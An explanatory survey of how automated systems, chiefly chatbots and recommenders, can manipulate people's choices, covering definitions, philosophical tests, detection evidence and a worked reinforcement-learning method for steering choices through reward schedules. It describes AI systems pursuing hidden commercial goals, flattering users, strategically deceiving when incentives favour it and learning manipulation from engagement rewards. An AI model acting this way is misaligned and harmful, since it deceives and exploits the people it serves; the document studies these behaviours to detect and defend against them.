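# Detecting and defending against manipulation of human choice by automated systems

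## What manipulation of choice is and what a detector can observe

Automated systems advise people on money and health, choose the videos and news they see, and lay out the screens where they shop. Companies that run these systems can use them to influence people's choices, and sometimes a system learns to do this without anyone planning it. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, often while hiding its aim. Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers study it but have no agreed definition.

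Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I start investing?" The company behind the chatbot earns more when customers buy high-risk products, and it has instructed the chatbot to sell them without the user's knowledge. The chatbot then has a hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues without the user knowing. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) paired this question with a hidden commercial objective in an experiment on everyday advice. A chatbot can pursue such an objective without lying. It can point out that shares have often beaten savings accounts, add that few people have got in yet, and leave out how much the product can lose.

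### Working definitions

Influence is any effect that one party has on what another believes, wants or does. A chatbot influences its user with almost any answer it gives, so influence alone is no cause for alarm.

Persuasion is influence through reasons or evidence that the person can examine. A reply persuades if it sets out fees, past returns and the odds of loss, and then argues for investing. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for both "rational persuasion", which appeals to reason and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the same broad sense,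 so a high score for "persuasive efficacy" there may reflect good arguments as well as manipulative ones.

Manipulation bypasses or impairs reasoning, and philosophers disagree about whether it is essentially a matter of bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Everyday examples are less contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) lists guilt trips, peer pressure, gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) and emotional blackmail, among others. Chatbot researchers use the word "tactic" for a recognisable move of this kind in a message.

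*Who judges the judges?* (2026), a framework for monitoring chatbots while they run, includes a constructed example similar to the investment case. A person in debt and out of work for six months asks about buying cryptocurrency to recover quickly. The chatbot's reply endorses the wish for a fast solution, warns that waiting may mean missing a unique opportunity, and suggests that 500 euros is enough to start. It fails all four of the framework's checks because it creates false urgency, exploits the person's distress, offers only one option without mentioning risk, and encourages reliance on a speculative strategy.

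Deception means deliberately causing false beliefs, as when a chatbot falsely claims that a fund has a state guarantee. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and they note that manipulation doesn't require it, since playing on someone's emotions need not give them a false belief. Coercion means openly threatening someone or removing their alternatives, as when a bank freezes a customer's account until she buys the fund.

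A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive change in how someone presents a choice, meant to help people choose better, such as listing a cheap, diversified fund first. Whether nudges are manipulative is disputed. Their defenders argue that something has to come first, so choosing the order on purpose is no worse than leaving it to accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle one of them to shove a rival out of the door. The reply seems right, but it does not settle which deliberate arrangements are manipulative.

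A dark pattern is a design feature of an interface or conversation that steers users against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that enrols an investor in a premium plan. A related practice, "sludge", makes an action needlessly difficult to discourage people from taking it, for example by requiring a ten-page form to withdraw money.

These categories overlap in real conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and also shames the client about his body. The investment chatbot can likewise present an accurate chart and then create false urgency. "Steering" is a neutral word for moving a person's choices towards a target, whether or not the means are manipulative.

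### From fixed screens to conversation

Concern about the manipulation of choice predates websites and apps. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps. A typical dark pattern of that period, such as a pre-ticked box, was the same for every visitor, and anyone who objected to it could take a screenshot.

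Recommender systems, which choose the next video, post or product for each user from a record of earlier behaviour, made this much harder because two users of one service no longer see the same thing. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the term "hypernudge" for digital environments that adapt to each user's habits of mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe how a system rewarded for keeping users engaged could learn to draw them into a long video series, because people who have already put hours into something tend to carry on whether or not they enjoy it. No single recommendation in that sequence looks objectionable, so a critic would have to see the whole sequence and have some idea of what the user would have watched otherwise.

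El-Sayed and colleagues see a new kind of risk in chatbots because a chatbot can adjust its approach to what the user has just written, a long conversation leaves room for steps too small to notice, and humans review only a small fraction of the conversations. If a user mentions that she is afraid of losing her savings, the chatbot can build its next reply around that fear. A user who mentions something else can get a different reply.

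In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an experimental chatbot that nudged people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing their money. Its instructions limited it to one tactic per reply and three uses of each tactic, and required it to back off when the user resisted. A fixed list of suspicious phrases would be a poor way to detect such a system.

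### Three sources of steering

An operator, the company or person who deploys a system, can instruct it to manipulate users. These instructions usually go in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, plays a financial adviser pitching a fund with high risks and opaque strategies. When the user assumes that the risks aren't really a concern, the model replies that every investment carries some risk, but then presents the opacity as flexibility and the fund as a possible "exciting opportunity".

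An operator can give a model a covert goal without naming any manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues tested two prompts that gave the model a covert goal. The first also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, while the second named none and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A search of system prompts for words like "guilt" or "urgency" would catch the first prompt but miss the second.

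Steering can also come from training, without any instruction. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Common rewards include clicks, watch time and users' approval. If the investment chatbot received reward for every deposit, replies that played on the fear of missing out would earn more reward whenever they brought in money, and training would tend to make them more frequent. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it. Language models can also learn manipulation by imitation, because the human text they learn from contains plenty of it. A system with an incentive for a behaviour may still not adopt it, because it has had too little training to find the behaviour or has too little power over its users for the behaviour to raise its reward.

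Finally, an outside attacker, who is neither the operator nor the user, might plant instructions in a web page that the chatbot reads while looking up funds, or flood a recommender with fake ratings. The company is then a victim too, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with its system prompt or training.

The three can look identical to a user, because any of them could produce the same claim that an opportunity is about to end. But they call for different remedies. An operator's instruction is written down, so a regulator can ask for it. A learned habit leaves no such record, and removing it means changing the training. To defend against an attacker, the company has to screen what goes into the system.

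### Five kinds of evidence, and who holds them

A detector, whether a person or a program, could draw on five kinds of observable evidence, but no one outside the company comes close to having all five.

| Evidence | In the investment case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | What the user viewed, bought and refused, and in what order | The company, for everyone; users, for themselves; researchers, in their own experiments or with the company's permission |
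| Messages | The text of the conversation | The user and usually the company; researchers, if users share it |
| Changes of belief | The user's rating of a statement about risky investments, before and after the chat | Nobody, unless someone asks at both points; in practice mostly researchers |
| Training objective | What the chatbot's training rewarded, and on what data | The developer; a regulator, where the law lets it demand the records |
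| Behaviour across many users | How often the chatbot recommends risky products, and to whom | The company in full; researchers and regulators in part, by posing as customers |

Choices are the observable evidence closest to the harm, since the harm lies in the purchase. But a single purchase could follow from good advice, from manipulation, or from a decision the user had made the week before. Records of choices become informative when there are many of them, or when someone knows how the options and rewards came to be arranged.

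Messages are the easiest evidence for an outsider to get, and they let a researcher measure propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics. But tactics are hard to identify reliably from messages alone. Smith and colleagues tried to do this without the system prompt or the chatbot's plan for each reply. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model doing the same task agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11. The team abandoned this approach and based its warnings on the chatbot's plan, which no outsider would have in a real product.

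Users also seem unlikely to fill the gap themselves. In the same experiment, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 1 in 20 of their messages, even though a notice after its third reply told them it could be manipulative. They were much more willing to dispute its claims.

Efficacy is how much a system changes what people believe or do, compared with a control group. The usual measure is belief shift, which is a person's rating of a statement after the conversation minus their rating before it. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's propensity, or how often it used manipulative tactics, did not consistently predict its efficacy, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Asking people directly whether a system influenced them gives weaker evidence than before-and-after ratings. They may not know, and some will agree just because the question invites agreement.

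A system's training objective can reveal a reason to manipulate before anyone is harmed. Carroll and colleagues point out that checking the objective is not enough, because a system with a harmless-looking objective can still be trained on data full of manipulative text. Some steering is visible only in behaviour across many users. If a chatbot recommends a risky fund to indebted customers twice as often as to wealthy ones, no single customer can tell. Studying a deployed recommender properly requires its owner's permission, and Carroll and colleagues observe that owners rarely give it because the findings might embarrass them.

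### Missed cases, false alarms and the baseline

A detector can miss manipulation that occurred or raise a false alarm where there was none. Making it more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. For example, a rule that flags every mention of a deadline will catch false urgency, but it will also flag an adviser who correctly warns that a tax allowance expires in April.

False alarms become a serious problem when manipulation is rare. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 conversations are manipulative. A detector catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. A company that suspended a chatbot at every alarm would usually be suspending it when it had not manipulated anyone, and users who saw that many false warnings would probably stop reading them.

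Any claim about effects also needs a baseline, which is what the person would have believed or chosen without the influence. Suppose the investor rates the statement "Investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial" at 35 out of 100 before the chat and at 50 afterwards, a belief shift of 15 points. If similar people who talked to a neutral chatbot moved up by 6 points on average, the hidden objective accounts for an estimated 9. That estimate holds for the group. Nobody can observe how this woman would have answered had she talked to the neutral chatbot instead, which is one reason individual complaints are so hard to prove.

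The person's starting point is easy to record but makes a bad baseline, because people change their minds all the time, often for the better. By that standard, a news service that kept its readers well informed would look like a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues instead discuss attempts to estimate "natural shifts", meaning how people's preferences would have changed without a recommender. This is the right comparison in principle, but it takes a good deal of guesswork for a service that people have used daily for years.

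Experimenters can create a baseline with a control group, and what that group receives determines what the result means. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs static information cards that leaned towards one option, much as the chatbot did, so the difference between the groups is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Shen and colleagues used chatbots instructed to stay balanced, so their comparison measures what a hidden objective adds to ordinary help. An investment chatbot that swayed people no more than a one-sided brochure would look harmless on the first comparison but could still look harmful on the second.

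## Tests for telling manipulation from persuasion

A control group can show how far a chatbot moved people, but it cannot show whether the chatbot moved them by fair means. That takes a test of what counts as fair, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several. The proposals agree about a flat lie. They come apart on cases like these:

- A letting company's chatbot quotes a flat's low monthly rent, accurately. On the company's instructions, it leaves out the very high heating and repair costs.
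- A doctor tells a heavy smoker, accurately and in alarming detail, what advanced lung disease is like, because she wants him to stop.
- A city makes clean energy the default for every household. Households can opt out, and would save money if they did.
- A video service trains its recommender on watch time. Nobody meant it to steer anyone, but it has learned to draw viewers into long series that they finish mainly because they have already put hours in.
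- A chatbot trained on users' approval tells a woman that her weak business plan is excellent, and she is about to put her savings into it.

The examples of the letting company and the energy default are based on two of the test cases that Cass Sunstein gives his readers in *Manipulation* (2025). Sunstein is a legal scholar who introduced the idea of the nudge with the economist Richard Thaler.

### Hidden influence

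The best-known test in work on online manipulation is whether the influence is hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison, since people usually know when someone is arguing with or threatening them.

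This is why Susser and colleagues accept some nudges, such as nutrition labels, which work only if shoppers read and think about them. They call placing healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified, because it works on shoppers who never notice the arrangement. They also say an advertisement for a psychiatrist would be harmless on a health website but manipulative if the advertiser showed it only to people it suspected were depressed, at the hours when they were likely to feel worst.

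The wording of the advertisement could be identical both times, so a program that read only messages could not apply this test. It would also need data on how the system chose whom to show the advertisement to and when, and on what the person knew about that. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how poorly people understand the system as a stand-in. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. Researchers could come closer to the test itself by explaining the chain to a random half of users and checking whether the effect disappears.

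The definition of manipulation also affects the choice of defence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, so the obvious remedy is to disclose the objective. Susser and colleagues doubt that a bare notice is enough, because people would have to understand who is manipulating them, by what strategy and why.

### Bypassing reason

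Another old idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning altogether. The textbook example is a subliminal message that makes cinema-goers buy a drink without thinking, though such messages probably never worked as well as people imagine. Applied strictly, this test identifies almost no manipulation, because even someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal. Widening it to cover any non-rational influence makes it include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, and few would call that manipulation.

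Some philosophers therefore take a middle position. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation uses people's reasoning while interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This account fits chatbots better than the subliminal model does, since a chatbot influences people through conversation. But it leaves open whether the relevant reasons are the ones people believe they have or the ones they actually have.

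In 2016 Sunstein called an action manipulative to the extent that it does too little to engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. In his 2025 book he offers two different accounts and doubts that any single definition will cover every case. He also distinguishes being manipulative from being wrong, because a manipulative act might be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient into avoiding a serious health risk. He proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for it, provided it identifies the forms worth regulating.

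A program could rate messages on Sunstein's scale by checking whether they mention alternatives and costs and leave time to think, but someone would have to decide how much is enough. It is harder to find out whether a message's arguments influenced people's choices. Researchers could replace the good arguments with weak ones, keep the tone and the deadline, and see whether people still chose the same way. If they did, the arguments had not mattered much. The test would still produce false alarms, because patients who trust a good doctor may not weigh her arguments either.

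### Faulty mental states

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something less relevant to the choice. The letting chatbot fails this test even though it makes no false statements, because it keeps the tenant's attention on the rent when the heating matters as much. The doctor passes if the smoker's fear is in proportion to his danger.

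The 1996 account had trouble with pressure, because nagging and emotional blackmail need not leave anyone with a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 deals with this by adding another kind of mistake, acting against one's better judgement. A father makes this mistake when he buys the phone after a week of nagging even though he thinks he shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all pressure works this way. It may not, since someone who gives in to a friend's threat to sulk for a month might judge, correctly, that helping for an afternoon is better than putting up with the sulking.

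Fact-checking software can handle the part of this test that concerns beliefs. To judge attention, a detector would need to rank what matters to this particular tenant, and to judge emotion, it would need a measure of how frightened a smoker ought to be. Scholars also disagree about whose standard applies. On Noggle's 1996 view, the manipulator tries to induce a state that the manipulator regards as faulty. Others say the state must be faulty in fact. The difference rarely matters for a crooked salesman, but it does for a language model. There is no agreed way to establish what a model regards as true, so the factual standard is easier to automate.

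### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, looks instead at how the manipulator picks a method. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he argues that someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make another person do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. He originally called this disregard carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

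A manipulator is indifferent about the method but may care a great deal about the other person's interests. A car salesman can believe that the car suits the buyer and still manipulate her, if he would have used any pitch that closed the sale. Parents of small children do much the same, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. His account, like Sunstein's, defines manipulation without settling when it is wrong.

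This may be the easiest of the philosophical tests to turn into an experiment on software. A tester can give the flattering chatbot a strong business plan and then a hopeless one. If it praises both equally, its praise is no evidence that a plan is good. The tester can also double the heating costs in the letting chatbot's data and see whether its answer changes. Training records would help too, because they could show whether the developer rewarded only approval or sales. A system trained that way got no reward for showing people the reasons they have, although it might still do so when good reasons happened to sell.

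### What people would choose if better informed

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly if they were better informed. He calls it deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Neither test depends on the influencer's state of mind. He intends this as a stricter standard for AI-generated content than people ordinarily apply to one another.

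*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, applies a similar idea to deception. It treats a misrepresentation as material if correcting it would plausibly change the user's understanding, reliance or decision in a way that matters to the task. The method covers omissions and unjustified agreement as well as false statements, so an auditor using it could fail both the letting chatbot and the flattering one.

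To apply Tarsney's test directly, researchers could let some prospective tenants talk to the letting chatbot, give others the full costs and a day to think, and compare which flats the two groups take. Someone has to decide what full information includes, which is easy for heating bills but may be most of what the two sides disagree about in a political argument. The test also depends heavily on luck. A chatbot that lies to push people towards the flat they would have wanted anyway does not count as manipulating them, while a doctor who passes on a respectable finding that later proves wrong might count as manipulating a patient. A recommender that someone has used for years may also have changed what she would endorse on reflection.

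### Four dimensions

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation draw: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An investigator can assess each separately.

One test for incentives uses causal influence diagrams. The investigator draws one node for what the system does, others for the things it affects, and one for its reward, then joins causes to effects with arrows. The system has an incentive to change a person if a path runs from its action through the person's state to its reward. For a recommender, today's recommendation affects the viewer's habits, and those habits affect tomorrow's watch time. A system that optimised over a single recommendation would have much less opportunity to increase its reward this way, because habits take longer to form. The difficult part is choosing the nodes, because it is not obvious how to separate a viewer's beliefs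 from her preferences.

For harm, they cite a proposal to check whether the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted. This also requires a baseline. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, and they don't think it is necessary either, since an untrained system could produce a manipulative message by chance.

### Where the tests disagree

In the table, "yes" means the case counts as manipulation under the test. Most verdicts are inferences from the definitions, but Klenk does say that designers act manipulatively when they steer people for their own good without trying to give them insight.

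| Test | Letting chatbot | Doctor | Energy default | Recommender | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No | If households don't notice it | Covert, but nobody intends it | Covert, but nobody intends it |
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | No | Mostly yes | Partly | No |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Yes | No, if the fear fits the danger | No, unless people mistake it for advice | If viewers act against their own judgement | Yes, if no deliberate attempt is needed |
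| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | No, unless any scare would have done | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein, 2016) | Yes | Slightly, if at all | To a degree | Yes | To a degree |
| Better-informed choice (Tarsney) | If the tenant would have refused | No | If the household would have opted out | If viewers would have stopped | Yes, if she would have kept her savings |
| Four dimensions (Carroll and colleagues) | Intent, covertness, probably harm | Intent to influence | Intent; perhaps covertness and harm | Incentive, covertness, perhaps harm; intent unclear | Incentive, covertness, probably harm; intent unclear |

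Under almost every test, the doctor is persuading and the letting chatbot is manipulating. The tests disagree most about the energy default, because it works through inertia rather than reasoning but need not deceive anyone. Whether the two trained systems count as manipulative depends mostly on whether manipulation requires intention. Anyone who trains a detector on labelled examples has in effect chosen a row of this table, and two careful people using different rows could label the same conversation differently.

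Some philosophers take such disagreements as a sign that no definition will work. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster concept with no sharp boundary. Cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, sharing features such as a lack of transparency and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses. On his view, a detector should report a score. That seems sensible for research, but a company still needs a threshold for switching something off.

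### Manipulation in the open

The test of whether an influence is hidden has attracted the most counterexamples. In one by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels so guilty that she cancels her trip, yet he need not hide anything from her. In another, by Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without concealing that he wants her to relapse. Shlomo Cohen adds in *Manipulation and Deception* (2018) that people sometimes actively cooperate in their own emotional manipulation.

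Susser and colleagues reply that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other, so someone who guilt-trips openly may deserve to be called manipulative but hasn't succeeded in manipulating anyone.

Klenk answers with the case of Zaire, an expert in online advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects more generally that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, a salesman's appeal to a buyer's pride stops being manipulation when she sees through it, even though he behaves the same way in either case. He thinks this puts the burden on victims and encourages governments to educate the public when they ought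 to restrain the manipulators.

A defender of the secrecy requirement could reply that an attempt to hide is enough. That answers the case of the salesman but not that of the colleague, who never tried to hide anything. The counterexamples seem to succeed, and secrecy is better treated as evidence of manipulation than as part of its definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a similar view, calling covertness a good proxy that can backfire. A detector that relied on secrecy alone would miss a companion chatbot that openly begged a lonely user not to log off. It might also miss flattery that the user knows about and enjoys. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) describes users as active participants in such deception.

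### Fear and other feelings

Feelings are often part of good reasoning, which is a problem for any test based on reason. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs don't seem manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Appealing to the Golden Rule means asking people to imagine how they would feel if they were treated the same way, and moral argument would be worse without such appeals.

One reply is to widen "reason" to include suitable emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we then need to know which emotional appeals are suitable, which is close to the question the test was meant to answer. Noggle's standard gives a partial answer, since we can check whether fear fits the danger. A detector that searched for frightening words would flag both the doctor and a man selling a useless lung tonic. To tell them apart, it would need medical facts about the risk and the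 remedy.

A factual message can still be manipulative. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of propaganda that contains nothing false or misleading and still seems tendentious. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which adding facts to a model's replies persuaded people more than personalising them did. A system built to change minds may well learn to argue from facts, in which case its choice of facts matters more than their accuracy.

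### Systems without clear intentions

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional, as does Noggle's 1996 account. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that accounts based on trickery work well when a fraudster uses a chatbot as a tool but poorly when manipulation emerges without anyone intending it, which may be the greater risk.

People's intentions are less clear-cut than these definitions suggest. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. Her gifts make the relatives feel guilty and seem manipulative, even though she doesn't consciously want to cause guilt. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires no more intent than aiming to get one's way while being reckless about the means. If a test for manipulation shouldn't require conscious intention in people, it presumably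 shouldn't require it in a recommender either.

Carroll and colleagues offer a definition that needs no claim about minds. A system intends to influence someone if one can understand its behaviour as the result of a reasoning or planning process about how that behaviour affects some objective. They mention several ways to look for this:

- An investigator can change the effects of an action and see whether the system adapts. Suppose guilt stops keeping users online and the system switches to flattery, which does. That looks like planning.
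- Criteria modelled on criminal law require that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Foresight is the hard part, because a language model has no readily accessible record of what it predicts about the world.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses the term "strategic deception" for a system that can produce true output but selectively deceives when rewards or instructions favour it. Researchers can look for this by asking the system the same question with and without a commission at stake. The paper cautions that the mechanism behind apparently deceptive output is often unclear, and a false answer may just be an error. A false answer that appears reliably with the commission and disappears without it would be hard to explain as an error.

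Klenk's test applies only to systems aimed at influencing people. Without that limit, even a railway timetable would fail, because no software cares about people's reasons. The timetable isn't aimed at getting anyone to travel. The recommender is covered because it is aimed at keeping people watching, so its effect on them is no accident even if nobody planned it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* draws a similar line around non-accidental influence. An investigator can then test for indifference by checking whether anything in the system's design or training favoured messages that show people their reasons, without settling whether software has a mind. A great deal of ordinary advertising would also fail this test, so a failure seems a better reason to investigate than to punish.

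### Harm to the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can leave people better off. Organ donation defaults are a standard example, because registrations rise greatly when people count as donors unless they opt out. (Carroll and colleagues also use this example, but their text reverses opt-in and opt-out.) If manipulation were harmful by definition, one would have to show a worse result before calling anything manipulation.

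Susser and colleagues reply that the basic harm is to the process of deciding. They imagine a person who has fought a bad habit all her life and wakes one day to find it gone. She would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about what had happened. They conclude that manipulation always carries a harm, which a large enough benefit can sometimes outweigh. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues instead that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any claim that manipulation has reduced someone's autonomy needs empirical evidence. Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because small manipulations that put nervous people at ease make social life possible.

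El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the harm in how an influence works, from outcome harm, the harm in what it leads to. They hold that deception always carries process harm because it circumvents rational decision-making, and Akbulut and colleagues say the same of manipulation in general. Outcome harm is less certain, since it arises only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. To measure these harms, Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is a particularly rough proxy because it also counts changes produced by good arguments.

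A detector that examines only process can miss serious losses. The letting chatbot uses no false urgency or appeals to guilt, so a search for known tactics would probably not flag it, even though its tenants pay for the heating all winter. The same detector would flag a clumsy guilt trip that every user laughed off. It would have correctly identified an attempt at manipulation, but a regulator looking for injured customers would find none.

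A detector built on outcomes can miss manipulation that happens to turn out well. Suppose a chatbot uses false urgency to sell a risky fund, and the fund doubles. The customer has no loss to report, and the chatbot will use the same trick on the next customer. An honest adviser whose sound recommendation happened to lose money would look worse than the chatbot. Outcome detectors also overlook harms that are trivial for each person but large across millions of users.

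Developers who test a model before release have a practical reason to start with process, because they can observe what the model writes before it affects any customers. But counting manipulative tactics cannot replace experiments on people, because how often a model uses them doesn't consistently predict how well they work. In those experiments, researchers cannot ethically talk participants into ruinous investments, so they measure small changes in belief and small sums of money, and have to infer how the same system might affect someone's savings.

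## How a system learns to steer choices through rewards

A system can steer people without using words, through a reward schedule. This is the rule that determines when a person gets a reward and for which choice. Shop software uses one when it selects which customers get a discount today, and game software uses one when it selects which chest holds the treasure.

Much of the research uses a task described in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which announced a competition for researchers. A participant chooses between two buttons 100 times. After each press, she learns whether she won a cent, but not what the other button would have paid. The designer of the reward schedule wants her to press one button, the target, as often as possible.

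The competition required exactly 25 prizes on each button, because otherwise the designer could easily steer the participant by putting every prize on the target. A prize counts towards the 25 even if the participant presses the other button and never finds it, so steering is still possible.

### Practising on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that finds such schedules by itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that earn it reward. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on people, so they first trained the system on a simulation.

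1. They took records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fitted a learner model, which predicts a person's next choice from her past ones. Theirs was a recurrent neural network, a network that reads events in order and keeps a running internal summary of them. After each round it takes in the person's last choice and its reward, updates the summary, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Fitting adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices people really made.
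2. They froze the learner model and trained a second network, which they call the adversary, against it. The adversary earned reward when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Because its training counted the total over a whole game, it could learn moves that only pay off many rounds later.
3. They tried the adversary on new people. The learner model now made no choices of its own. It followed each person's real choices and kept its summary up to date, and the adversary used the summary to set the next reward.

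An adversary that responds to the person's choices in this way is "closed-loop". Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an "open-loop" version that receives no information about the person's choices.

Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement that each learner model's summary consisted of only 3 to 10 numbers, depending on the task. They kept the networks small partly because an adversary may push people into situations that the original records never covered, where a more flexible model could make wild predictions.

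### Steering as a control problem

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats an attack on a learning system as a problem in control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats. A controller observes the state of something, applies an input, and the state changes according to some rule. Zhu had machine learners in mind, but a learner model supplies such a rule for people too. With left as the target, the two-button task looks like this:

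- **State:** $s_t = (x_t, t, n^L_t, n^R_t)$, where $x_t$ is the learner model's summary of the person so far, $t$ is the round, and $n^L_t$ and $n^R_t$ are the numbers of prizes already placed on the left and right.
- **Action:** $u_t = (u^L_t, u^R_t)$, where each entry is 1 for a prize and 0 for none. The adversary therefore has four options in every round, and it must pick one before the person presses.
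- **Dynamics:** the person presses button $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid x_t)$ and receives $r_t$, which is whatever the adversary placed there. The summary then becomes $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, r_t)$. The fitted network provides both $\pi$ and $f$.
- **Budget:** $\sum_t u^L_t = \sum_t u^R_t = 25$.
- **Objective:** maximise the expected number of rounds, out of 100, in which $a_t$ is left.

The state has to include the round and the prizes already placed because of the budget. A prize used now is unavailable later, so the best action in round 90 depends on how many prizes are left. The program also enforces the budget directly. It stops assigning prizes to a button after 25, and if the number of prizes still to be placed equals the number of rounds left, it places one in every remaining round.

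Zhu's own example has no budget. The attacker can change any reward by any amount $u_t$, but incurs a penalty of $u_t^2$ for doing so and a further penalty whenever the learner picks the wrong option. This setup suits an attacker who fears that large changes will attract attention. A fixed budget better fits a shop with a set number of coupons to give out.

### Equal totals, unequal experience

A small example shows how timing alone can favour one button. Take a simulated learner that keeps an estimate $Q$ of each button's value, starting at 0. After each press it moves that button's estimate halfway towards the result, which is 1 for a prize and 0 for nothing:

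$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.5\,(r - Q)$$

It then presses left with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4(Q_L - Q_R)})$, so equal estimates give even odds. This is a simple version of Q-learning, a standard model of learning from reward.

Consider a game that lasts four rounds, with one prize on each button. If both prizes are in the same round, neither button has an advantage, and the learner presses left half the time on average. If the left prize is in round 1 and the right prize is in round 4, the learner has a 50% chance of finding the left prize. When it does, its chance of pressing left in round 2 rises to 88%. The right prize can't affect its choices because no rounds remain. Averaged over all possible games, the learner presses left about 60% of the time.

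A schedule that reacts to the learner has more room to work. Here is one possible game of eight rounds, with three prizes on each button:

| Round | Chance of pressing left | Where the prize is | Learner presses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Left | Left | Prize |
| 2 | 88% | Left | Left | Prize |
| 3 | 95% | Right | Left | Nothing |
| 4 | 82% | Right | Left | Nothing |
| 5 | 68% | Neither | Right | Nothing |
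| 6 | 68% | Left | Left | Prize |
| 7 | 91% | Right | Left | Nothing |
| 8 | 77% | Neither | Left | Nothing |

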